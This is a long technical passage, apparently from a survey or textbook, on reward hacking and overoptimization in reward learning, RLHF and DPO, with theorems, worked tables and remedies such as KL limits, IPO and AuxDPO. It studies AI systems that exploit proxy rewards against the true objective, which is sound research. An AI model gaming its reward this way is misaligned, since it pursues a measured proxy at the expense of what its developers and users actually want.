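For tasks with many steps, visit counts replace the three probabilities. The visit count of a state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Expected reward is the sum of the visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the visit counts. Skalse and colleagues prove that the argument works for any set that contains some policy and all policies sufficiently close to it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically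 or one of them is constant. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.

The expected reward is linear in the visit counts for any reward that assigns one number to each action in each state, whether it is a weighted sum of features or a neural network. A more expressive reward model therefore satisfies the theorem only if the fitted reward ranks every policy correctly.

### Finite sets of policies

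If the robot has only finitely many policies, most of the wedges contain no policy, so useful unhackable proxies can exist. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually turning the true reward into its negative. At some point, two policies that the true reward ranks differently first become tied. The reward at that point reverses none of the true reward's preferences between policies, but it no longer gives the same ranking.

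*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, turning the preference between them into a tie makes the proxy constant.

A simplification is an unhackable proxy that turns strict preferences into ties and keeps every existing tie. The proxy in the table's first row is unhackable but not a simplification, because it breaks the true reward's tie between the bedroom and the kitchen. Simplifications can be hard to find because one tie can force others. If cleaning the attic makes no difference when the other two rooms are clean, the attic's value must be zero, so cleaning it makes no difference in any other case.

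The set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment is finite, but a language model samples its responses, so the guarantee for finite sets doesn't cover it.

### Omitted attributes that compete for the same resources

The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but training might never take it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimization is certain to end badly. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once those are fully used, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the agent optimizes it as far as the resources allow.

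Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between the polish and the accuracy of a report. The level of each attribute is the natural logarithm of the hours spent on it, and the true utility is the sum of the two levels. The proxy is the level of polish alone.

| Hours on polish | Hours on accuracy | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
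| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

At first the proxy moves time to where it is more valuable. Later it gives up more and more accuracy for almost no polish.

Suppose that, for every level u, the set of feasible states with true utility of at least u is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute to an extreme is either impossible or undesirable. Then, by the theorem, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings true utility down to any level you name, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, if someone always spends half an hour checking accuracy, this limits the fall, and true utility ends at 1.56, which is worse than at the start but not catastrophic.

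Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

They prove that three remedies work, assuming that utility is concave and the resource constraint convex:

- The agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level. With a proxy equal to the true utility at those levels, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility.
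- The person updates the proxy at regular intervals so that it contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most utility gained per unit of resource. In the example, an extra hour is worth about 0.5 on polish and 0.125 on accuracy at the start, so polish is the right proxy until both have 5 hours.
- The person updates the proxy to contain the most and least sensitive attributes, while the agent keeps the others fixed. This reaches the best possible state. Convexity matters here because it ensures that a state which no such trade can improve is a global optimum.

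The second remedy also requires the agent to work slowly enough for the person to keep up, and to put any resources it frees by reducing an omitted attribute into the proxy. An agent that wasted these resources could destroy a lot of accuracy for a tiny gain in polish, and switching it off immediately would then give the best guaranteed outcome.

All three remedies need information that a developer who left something out of the reward may not have. An agent needs some way to measure accuracy to hold it fixed, and a person has to notice that accuracy has become scarce before adding it to the proxy.

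### A robot that detects a missing feature

Sometimes the learner can detect that its reward is missing something. Robots have often learned from people by fitting a linear reward on hand-chosen features, and such a robot normally treats every correction as evidence about the feature weights. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm also estimate whether any weights could explain what a person did.

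The arm carried a cup from a shelf to a table. Its cost function, a negative reward, was a weighted sum of three features: speed, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. The model assumes that a person chooses trajectory x with probability proportional to

exp(−β θ · Φ(x))

where Φ(x) lists the features, θ is a weight vector of length 1 and β measures how consistently the person's choices follow the weights. Developers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimated it along with θ. If β is low for every θ, no weighting explains the person's behavior. In a linear reward without the restriction to length 1, β is simply the length of the weight vector.

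Twelve people first gave demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct weights with high confidence. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot had low confidence in every weighting. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop.

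For physical corrections, the robot needed a quicker estimate. Let u be the person's push and u* the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. If someone pushes with force 5 and a push of 4.9 would have done the same, the difference of squares is about 1. If a push of 1 would have been enough, it is 24, so the estimated confidence is about 24 times lower. The person was probably trying to change something that the robot doesn't represent.

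The robot turns this estimate into a probability that its features explain the push, using a conversion calibrated on corrections from another 12 people. It then scales its usual update to the weights by that probability, so a push that its features can't explain barely changes them.

In the main study, 12 participants corrected the arm in four tasks, using both this method and the standard one, which fixes β. In two tasks the cup was too high, and in two it was tilted. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each kind. Regret here is the difference in features between the final trajectory and the desired one.

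| Measure | Relevant feature missing | Relevant feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total change in the weights during learning | smaller with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | no significant difference (p = 0.16) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between methods. This makes sense, because the method prevents wrong updates but doesn't supply the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an unsure robot could also stop and ask, or switch to a richer set of features.

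Confidence can also be low because people don't choose the way the formula assumes, and the method can't distinguish this from a missing feature. The method also becomes less sensitive as the model becomes more expressive, because a flexible model can fit almost any single correction. Detecting an omission then takes more data and more varied data. A short list of features is more likely to omit something, but the omission is easier to detect.

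### Limits on optimization

Developers usually stop training early or penalize distance from the reference policy. The unhackability theorem still holds under any such limit. If the reference policy gives every response positive probability, the policies within any fixed KL divergence of it include all those close enough to it, and the crossing-planes argument applies among them. The limit does reduce the possible damage. If true rewards span a range of W, a KL divergence of K can change the expected true reward by at most W√(K/2). The omitted-attribute theorem no longer holds, because the agent cannot push the proxy to its extreme. In the report-writing example, an agent that stopped at 5 hours of polish would do as well as possible.

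*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes ignoring small reversals caused by errors in a model of the environment. The same idea works for rewards. If expected proxy reward and expected true reward differ by at most ε for every allowed policy, the two rewards can't rank a pair of policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than ε.

Another approach is to require only that the trained policy does no worse than the reference. *Correlated Proxies* assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the reference policy, and proves a lower bound on the gain in true reward. The bound uses the χ² divergence, the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over responses drawn from the reference policy. For a single prompt, let G be the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. The true reward cannot fall below its starting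 level if

G / √χ² ≥ √(1 − r²)

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the policy's movement and the proxy, and the right side is the sine of the angle between the proxy and the true reward. When the condition holds, the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees, so the policy can't move away from the true reward.

In the word-count example, where the true reward of the reference policy is 0.98, r is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.80:

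| KL penalty β | G / √χ² | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The condition fails just as the policy becomes worse than the reference. But a developer needs to know r to use it. The comparisons in that example covered only 50-word and 200-word answers, on which the correlation is exactly 1. A developer who estimated r from them would set the threshold at zero and allow unlimited optimization. Even a random sample of 100 answers from the reference policy has a 37% chance of including no 800-word answer.

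*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar rule for tasks with many steps and uses it to explain why true reward often rises before it falls. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. Training moves through this solid in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true reward. Given an upper bound on the angle between the rewards, the rule stops training once the proxy gain per unit of distance is too small to rule out a fall in true reward.

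In 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule may not protect against a fall if the true angle is larger than the assumed bound. Karwowski and colleagues also give a training objective that maximizes the worst-case true reward within the angle bound. When this objective is written in terms of visit counts, every local maximum is a global maximum, so it has no misleading optima and also protects against a misspecified reward.

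More recent work keeps the reference policy as the benchmark. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy for the worst case among true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. The best policy doesn't depend on the mean or spread of the true reward, so the developer doesn't need to know them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy itself and proves, under its assumptions, that optimizing the repaired reward yields a policy no worse than the reference.

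*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes best-of-n sampling with noise added to the selection. Suppose the reward model's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the noise has scale σ. As n grows, the average error in the selected response's score approaches s²/σ, whereas in ordinary best-of-n it grows without limit.

Without any limit on optimization, a slightly wrong proxy can ruin the result. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward M for reaching its real goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy also gives a small reward for a stepping stone on the way to the goal. By staying on the stepping stone, the agent earns an average proxy reward of M/20 per step, more than it would earn by pursuing the goal, so the best policy under the proxy never leaves.

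## Overfitting when the policy itself serves as the reward

DPO has no separate reward model, so an error in fitting the reward is an error in the policy. Developers have used it for large open models such as Llama 3 and OLMo. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that β, the strength of the KL penalty, doesn't affect the best policy when annotators are unanimous. A different loss fixes this, but it doesn't determine how the policy should treat responses that nobody compared.

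### A gap that grows without limit

Take a prompt with two responses, A and B, and let h be the gap between their log-ratios:

h = log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))

The implicit reward gap is βh. If A wins a share q of the votes, the DPO loss is lowest where σ(βh) = q, which gives h = log(q / (1 − q)) / β. When q is below 1, β works as intended, and doubling it halves h. When the vote is unanimous (q = 1), the loss keeps falling as h grows, so the optimum gives B no probability, whatever the value of β. Changing β then affects only how fast training approaches this optimum.

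Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which DPO measures success. They consider a family of objectives that maximize

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution that produced the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. On this scale, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, and a win rate of 100% is worth infinitely much. No finite KL penalty can outweigh that.

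Small samples of votes are often unanimous even though true preferences rarely are. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, three votes will all favor A 51% of the time. With one vote per pair, as in most alignment datasets, every pair is unanimous. At the same 80% preference, one vote in five goes to B, and for those pairs the optimal policy assigns zero probability to A, the better response.

An explicit reward model fitted to the exact optimum would have the same infinite gap. Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF avoids the problem because developers regularize the reward model and don't fit it completely. The ridge penalty of 0.1 in the earlier example limits the reward gap on a unanimous pair to about 1.6. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the trained policy then gives A 84% at β = 1 and 54% at β = 10, so a larger β again keeps the policy closer to the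 reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks the step at which developers had been limiting the gap.

### A squared loss with a finite target

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the remedy that Azar and colleagues propose, sets Ψ(q) = q. The policy then maximizes its probability of beating a response from the data, which can't exceed 1. For each comparison, with h now measured from winner to loser, the loss is

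(h − 1/(2β))²

If A wins a share q of the votes, the best gap is (2q − 1)/(2β), which equals 1/(2β) when A wins every vote. The table shows the probability that the optimal policy gives A when the reference policy gives each response 50%.

| Share of votes for A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
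| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

DPO with β = 10 moves from 61% to 100% when the last dissenting votes disappear, while IPO hardly changes.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three responses, A, B and C, with one vote per pair. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. They trained a policy with one free logit per response for 18,000 steps, using ten random seeds. DPO learned to always give A at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when the penalty was strong. At a penalty strength of β = 1, IPO's exact optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

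A drawback of the finite target is that the squared loss penalizes a gap for being too large as well as too small. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that a vote that should strengthen the case for a response can therefore reduce its lead. If the data contain only the votes for A over B and for B over C, IPO puts each pair 1/(2β) apart, so A and C are 1/β apart. Adding a vote for A over C reduces that distance by a third, because the new vote has its own target of 1/(2β) and the optimum is a compromise among the three. The target is also the same for every unanimous pair, however much better the winner is.

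### Many policies with the same loss

Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum if the data distribution and the reference policy give positive probability to exactly the same responses. The loss is quadratic in the policy's logits and is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the policy.

The condition on the data is essential. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each, and annotators compare only A with B, choosing A 73% of the time. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A is 2.7 times as probable as B. It doesn't depend on C at all. These policies therefore all attain the minimum:

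| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C keeps its reference share | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| C almost disappears | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| C takes over | 0.73% | 0.27% | 99% |

IPO requires a different ratio between A and B but allows the same freedom with C, as an example in the appendix to the IPO paper shows. For DPO, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a general way to construct a new optimal policy from any existing one. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the compared responses by the same small number, which can be as close to zero as you like, and distributes the remaining probability among the other responses in any way. Every ratio in the loss stays the same, so the new policy is also optimal.

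Unanimous votes make this worse because the loss then no longer fixes the ratios either. Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a free parameter for each response. DPO's loss approaches its lower limit as the ratio of each losing response's probability to its winner's approaches zero. The winners need only have some positive probability. A policy can therefore have a loss close to this limit and almost never give any response that an annotator preferred.

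Standard RLHF doesn't have this freedom. Once the reward model has scored C, the formula for π_r determines a single policy. If the reward model gives A a reward of 1 and the other two 0, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives A a probability of 58% and the others 21% each. The score for C may be wrong, since nobody compared it, but the KL penalty does apply to C, because the training objective includes the policy's own samples.

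*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) frames this difference in terms of coverage. DPO and IPO both lose their guarantees if the data cover only part of the response space. A policy can minimize the IPO loss and still have a value of minus infinity under the RLHF objective, because it gives responses that the reference policy never would. Methods like DPO and IPO therefore need global coverage, meaning data on every response a candidate policy might give. RLHF that samples from the current policy needs only local coverage, meaning data on responses that policies near the reference would give.

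### How training reaches a bad optimum

A bad optimum might do no harm if training never found it, so Fisch and colleagues analyse the path of gradient descent in a very simple policy. The policy is a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently, with probability proportional to exp(θ_i) for word i. The log-probability of a response depends on its word counts, c(y), and on a normalizing term that is the same for all responses of the same length.

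Suppose that the winner and the loser both have n words, and let Δ = c(y_w) − c(y_l). The normalizing terms cancel in the DPO loss, whose gradient always points along Δ. Starting from zero, the parameters are therefore sΔ after any number of steps, where s is positive and keeps growing. Now compare the winner with a response ŷ that repeats n times the word with the largest entry in Δ. The difference in their log-probabilities is

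s · (c(y_w) · Δ − n · max Δ)

The bracket is never positive, because the average Δ over the winner's n words cannot exceed the maximum. Unless all its words reach that maximum, the winner's probability keeps falling relative to that of ŷ and goes to zero.

For example, suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", and there is one vote for "the cat sat" over "the dog sat". The responses differ in one word, so training raises the parameter for "cat" and lowers the one for "dog". The gap h equals 2s.

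| Gap h | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56% | 1.56% | 1.56% |
| 2 | 2.07% | 0.28% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.86% | 0.02% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.004% | under 0.001% | 96% |

The probability of the winning response rises at first and then collapses. The initial rise is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that an upper bound on that probability falls at every step. Fisch and colleagues note that the decline is fastest when the two responses are nearly the same, so stopping training early enough for such pairs can mean stopping too early for others.

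The DPO loss is convex for this policy, so gradient descent doesn't get stuck and drives the loss towards its lower limit. The policy fails because of where that limit lies. IPO stops at a gap of 1/(2β), which is 2 for β = 0.25 but 10 for β = 0.05. With the weaker penalty (β = 0.05), it ends in the last row of the table, as DPO eventually does.

Recurrent networks behave similarly in a small test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* uses a tree in which a policy makes three successive choices, each from three options. The researchers first trained the network on three demonstrations, then on a single preference between two of them. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the policy gave substantial probability to paths absent from the data. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which becomes zero once βh reaches 1, so bounding the gap did not prevent this. Repeated DPO runs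 with the same settings distributed the probability differently, as expected if many policies fit equally well.

However, the probability of preferred responses can fall even while the policy improves. Developers usually train the reference policy on those responses first, which makes the average of log(π / π_ref) over them close to −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This quantity becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. In the paper's language-model experiments, win rates rose at first as this average fell, and declined only after it had fallen further.

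### Overoptimization within one pass through the data

Those experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β for one epoch (one pass through the data). GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones, and the models' win rate served as a proxy for the true reward.

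For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. When β was small, most runs did best after about a quarter of the epoch, or roughly 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. No run went through the data twice, so repetition can't be the cause of the decline.

IPO was less prone to this decline and usually stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β. SLiC also has a finite target but performed about as well as DPO, which suggests that a bounded gap does not fully explain IPO's advantage. IPO's squared loss penalizes gaps above the target, while SLiC's hinge loss does not.

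Larger models overoptimized less. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference policy and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. In DPO and its relatives, one network is both policy and reward, so we can't separate the effects of policy size and reward model size in these runs. Gao and colleagues used separate networks and found that a larger reward model delayed the peak in true reward, while a larger policy hardly moved it. The larger models therefore probably overoptimized less because their implicit rewards were better.

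A regression of the implicit reward on summary length alone supports this reading. Length explained much more of the variation in reward in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and more under tight KL limits than under loose ones. The researchers hypothesize that a model with little capacity relies on the simplest feature that fits the votes. Adding a penalty on length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the decline.

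The usual training statistics did not reveal the overfitting. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward and the training loss both had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models were better on both measures.

### Loss curvature

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, explain part of IPO's advantage by the shape of its loss. Their bound on how far the trained policy falls short of a benchmark policy depends on the curvature of the loss and the coverage of the data.

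This follows from the earlier argument about strong convexity, applied to the policy's log-ratios. The second derivative of the squared loss is 2 everywhere, while that of the log loss is only 0.0066 at a reward gap of 5, so the same excess loss allows far larger errors in the gap under the log loss.

In a summarization test, the squared loss did better than the log loss, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted. Leaving π_ref out of the loss made the policy slightly but consistently worse. Their theory uses a modest benchmark, because methods that learn only from a fixed set of comparisons can't in general match the best policy available to RLHF with fresh samples.

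Their framework treats early stopping as a restriction on the class of policies. After a limited number of gradient steps, the weights are still close to their initial values, so the gaps are finite even with the log loss. The developer's choice of when to stop determines the size of the gaps, as the choice of norm bound does for a linear reward. The Pythia results show that the right time to stop can come early in the first epoch.

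### Matching an explicit reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring back the explicit reward model but keep DPO's simple training. They first fit a reward model r to the comparisons in the usual way, then train the policy to reproduce its reward gaps by minimizing

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βh)²

where h is the log-ratio gap between the two responses. This changes DPO's loss and is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Since r is finite, so is the target, and unlike IPO's target it can be larger for a clear difference in quality than for a marginal one. The reward model can also be larger than the policy.

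If the pairs used for distillation include every possible response, the policy with the lowest loss is exactly the optimal policy for r. Otherwise, the loss constrains responses outside the pairs no more than DPO does. However, distillation doesn't need human votes on the pairs, so a developer can add new responses by scoring them.

To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues built datasets with a deliberate length bias. They relabelled the data using an "oracle" reward model trained on human choices between summaries, then drew training sets of 30,000 comparisons each. The longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the comparisons, depending on the set, compared with 61% in the full relabelled data. All the reward models and policies started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model.

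When the longer summary won half the time or less, distillation achieved a higher oracle reward than either DPO or IPO (p < 0.01). An ensemble of five reward models usually did even better. Each model had learned from a subset with a different length bias, and the policy could match whichever model was closest for each example. When the data favored short summaries, the closest model was often one with the opposite bias. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, a single reward model worked best.

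The ensemble worked because its designers knew that length was the distorting feature. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons without an added bias, the differences were small:

| Method | Wins against the starting policy | Wins against DPO | Losses against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.2% | – | – |
| Distillation, one reward model | 65.6% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
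| Distillation, ensemble | 65.8% | 49.7% | 46.9% |

Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged these comparisons. Distillation from one reward model tied exactly with DPO, so its benefit appears mainly when the data are skewed.

### Adding pessimism

Another of their methods, pessimistic DPO, adds κ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the original loss, with κ > 0. This divergence is the reverse of the usual penalty. It averages log(π_ref / π) over responses from the reference policy, so it becomes very large if the trained policy assigns almost no probability to a response that the reference policy often produces.

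The added term solves both of DPO's problems when each response has a free logit and the reference policy gives every response some probability. It is strictly convex in the logits and grows without limit in every direction, except when the same constant is added to all of them. The DPO loss is convex and never negative, so the sum has exactly one optimal policy for any set of comparisons. Suppose again that the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each, and that A wins every vote against B. With β = κ = 1, the optimal policy gives them 53%, 13% and 33%. C keeps exactly its reference share because no comparison involves it.

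This term counts as pessimism because it steers the policy away from relying on any one reward that fits the data. Many implicit rewards have almost the lowest DPO loss, and the method picks one whose policy stays close to the reference. Fisch and colleagues also prove that, for a set of explicit candidate rewards, the policy with the best worst-case result is the optimal policy for the candidate whose optimal policy has the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π). The proof exchanges a maximum and a minimum, which requires the set to contain all averages of its members.

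Without those averages, the theorem can fail. Suppose one candidate gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. If the reference policy gives each response 50%, any change lowers the expected reward under one of the candidates, so the cautious choice is to keep the reference policy. The theorem would instead give the optimal policy for one of the two candidates. The ensemble method similarly trains the policy to match the closest reward model, so its good results on length bias aren't evidence that it protects against the worst case.

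In the summarization tests, pessimistic DPO reduced the fall in the probabilities of the compared responses but showed no advantage over the distillation methods. Its optimum is unique but still depends on biased votes. Distillation from a single reward model is subject to the same bias, which suggests that the explicit reward model generalized better from those votes than the policy did.

| Remedy | What it alters | Gap on a unanimous pair | Responses that nobody compared |
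|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | the loss | 1/(2β) | undetermined |
| Distillation | the loss | the reward model's gap divided by β | undetermined unless added to the pairs |
| Early stopping | the class of policies | depends on the stopping time | depend on the path of training |
| Pessimistic DPO | adds pessimism | finite, set by β and κ | keep their reference probability |

The categories overlap. Agarwal and colleagues treat the cross-entropy term in the version of SLiC they describe as a restriction on the policy class, but it differs from KL(π_ref ‖ π) only by a constant. Either way, it limits how far the policy can lower the probability of the reference policy's usual responses. None of the four remedies can make up for a policy class too small to express the true reward.

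### Sampling from the current policy

A developer can also change the data by collecting comparisons between responses from the policy as it trains. If the policy shifts towards an unseen response, that response soon appears in the comparisons. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of this online form of DPO. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes an approach that needs only two rounds of data collection if the developer chooses the first set of responses carefully.

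Calandriello and colleagues tested online versions of DPO and IPO on summarizing news articles. The policy had 770 million parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on human choices labeled each new pair. With the best penalty strength for each method, PaLM 2 rated IPO's summaries above DPO's 61% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4 points across runs. The two losses behaved alike under a weak penalty, but IPO's win rate fell much faster under a strong one because its penalty actually kept the policy near the reference.

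Fresh responses solve the coverage problem only if the judgments of them are good. In this experiment the judgments came from a learned model, which the policy could exploit in the same way as an explicit reward.

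## DPO when the policy class is too small

DPO can fail in a different way when the policy cannot represent every distribution over responses. This is true of every real language model, because possible responses far outnumber its weights, and developers often train only some of those weights. DPO treats β log(π / π_ref) as the reward, so limiting the policy also limits the reward, even if nobody chose a simple reward model. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then leave a policy worse than before training, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect solver.

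### The rewards that a policy class implies

The policy class is the set of policies that training can produce. If this class contains every distribution, DPO's implicit reward can match any reward function. Now suppose the policy has d parameters, θ, and there are m combinations of prompt and response. Each θ gives a list of m implicit rewards. Together, these lists form a surface with at most d dimensions in an m-dimensional space. If d is much smaller than m, almost every reward function lies off this surface.

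The simplest case is a log-linear policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(θ · ψ) for a fixed list of features ψ. Its implied reward is βθ · ψ, plus a shift that depends only on the prompt. DPO then fits a linear reward, and its loss is convex in θ. A neural network implies a curved surface, but near the reference parameters θ₀ the surface is almost flat:

β log(π_θ / π_ref) ≈ β (θ − θ₀) · ∇ log π_θ₀(y | x)

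The gradient of the log-probability serves as the features. The approximation improves as β grows because the fitted rewards stay bounded, so θ must stay within order 1/β of θ₀, and the error is also of order 1/β.

Now suppose that people follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward r*, and that they compare responses a and b n_ab times. Gopalan and colleagues show that, apart from sampling noise in the votes, DPO chooses the implied reward r that minimizes

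Σ n_ab · KL( P*(a preferred to b) ‖ P_r(a preferred to b) )

Each term measures how far the predicted preference probability is from the true one. If r* lies on the surface, the minimum is zero and DPO returns the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise DPO projects r* onto the surface, and the projection depends on the counts n_ab, as the fit of a misspecified linear reward does.

### A reversed preference order

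In their example, one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of 1/3. The implied rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so the policy can raise A's implied reward only by lowering B's. The class does contain good policies, since any negative θ makes B, the best response, the most likely.

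People prefer A to C 73% of the time. These votes are correct, but the policy can fit them only by increasing θ, which makes B less likely. Votes on the other two pairs push θ down. If annotators compare A with B as often as B with C, the fitted θ is positive once they compare A with C more than about 3.6 times as often as either of those pairs. The table gives results at β = 1 for DPO, IPO and AuxDPO, the correction the paper proposes.

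| Comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Method | θ | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.97 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 1.03 |
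| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |

With unbalanced comparisons, DPO makes the best response the least likely. Infinite reward gaps don't cause this, because no pair has a unanimous vote. With IPO's finite target, the policy moves less but still in the wrong direction. Better coverage wouldn't help either, because the reference policy already produces all three responses equally often and annotators compare every pair. Global coverage, though necessary for DPO, is therefore not sufficient.

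Two-stage RLHF cannot lower the true reward in this way if its learned reward is accurate. The reference policy is in the policy class and has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on reward minus penalty must have at least as high a reward.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trace a separate problem to the reference policy. If the reference policy favors the losing response strongly enough, the DPO loss can fall while the trained policy still favors that response.

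### AuxDPO

The correction starts from what RLHF needs to know about the reward. In the example, a small change in θ away from zero shifts probability between A and B and leaves C's share almost unchanged. For a large β, RLHF's choice therefore depends only on the gap between A's and B's rewards, and C's reward is irrelevant. In general, two rewards lead to nearly the same RLHF policy if their difference δ satisfies

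average of δ(x, y) ∇ log π_θ₀(y | x) over responses from π_ref = 0

In the example, this condition says that δ must be the same for A and B.

AuxDPO adds such a δ to the implied reward while fitting the votes, then discards it. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of (−½, ½, 0), which the policy can represent with βθ = −½, and (1½, 1½, 0), which is an allowed δ. This sum predicts every preference probability exactly, so θ is −0.5 for both sets of comparisons, whatever the counts. For a log-linear policy, the problem stays convex because the reward gaps are linear in θ and δ.

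Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approximates the RLHF policy when β is large. In the example, the exact RLHF optimum at β = 10 is θ = −0.053, and AuxDPO gives −0.050. At β = 1, the exact optimum is about −1.0, with a true reward of 1.42, and AuxDPO achieves less than half of the possible improvement.

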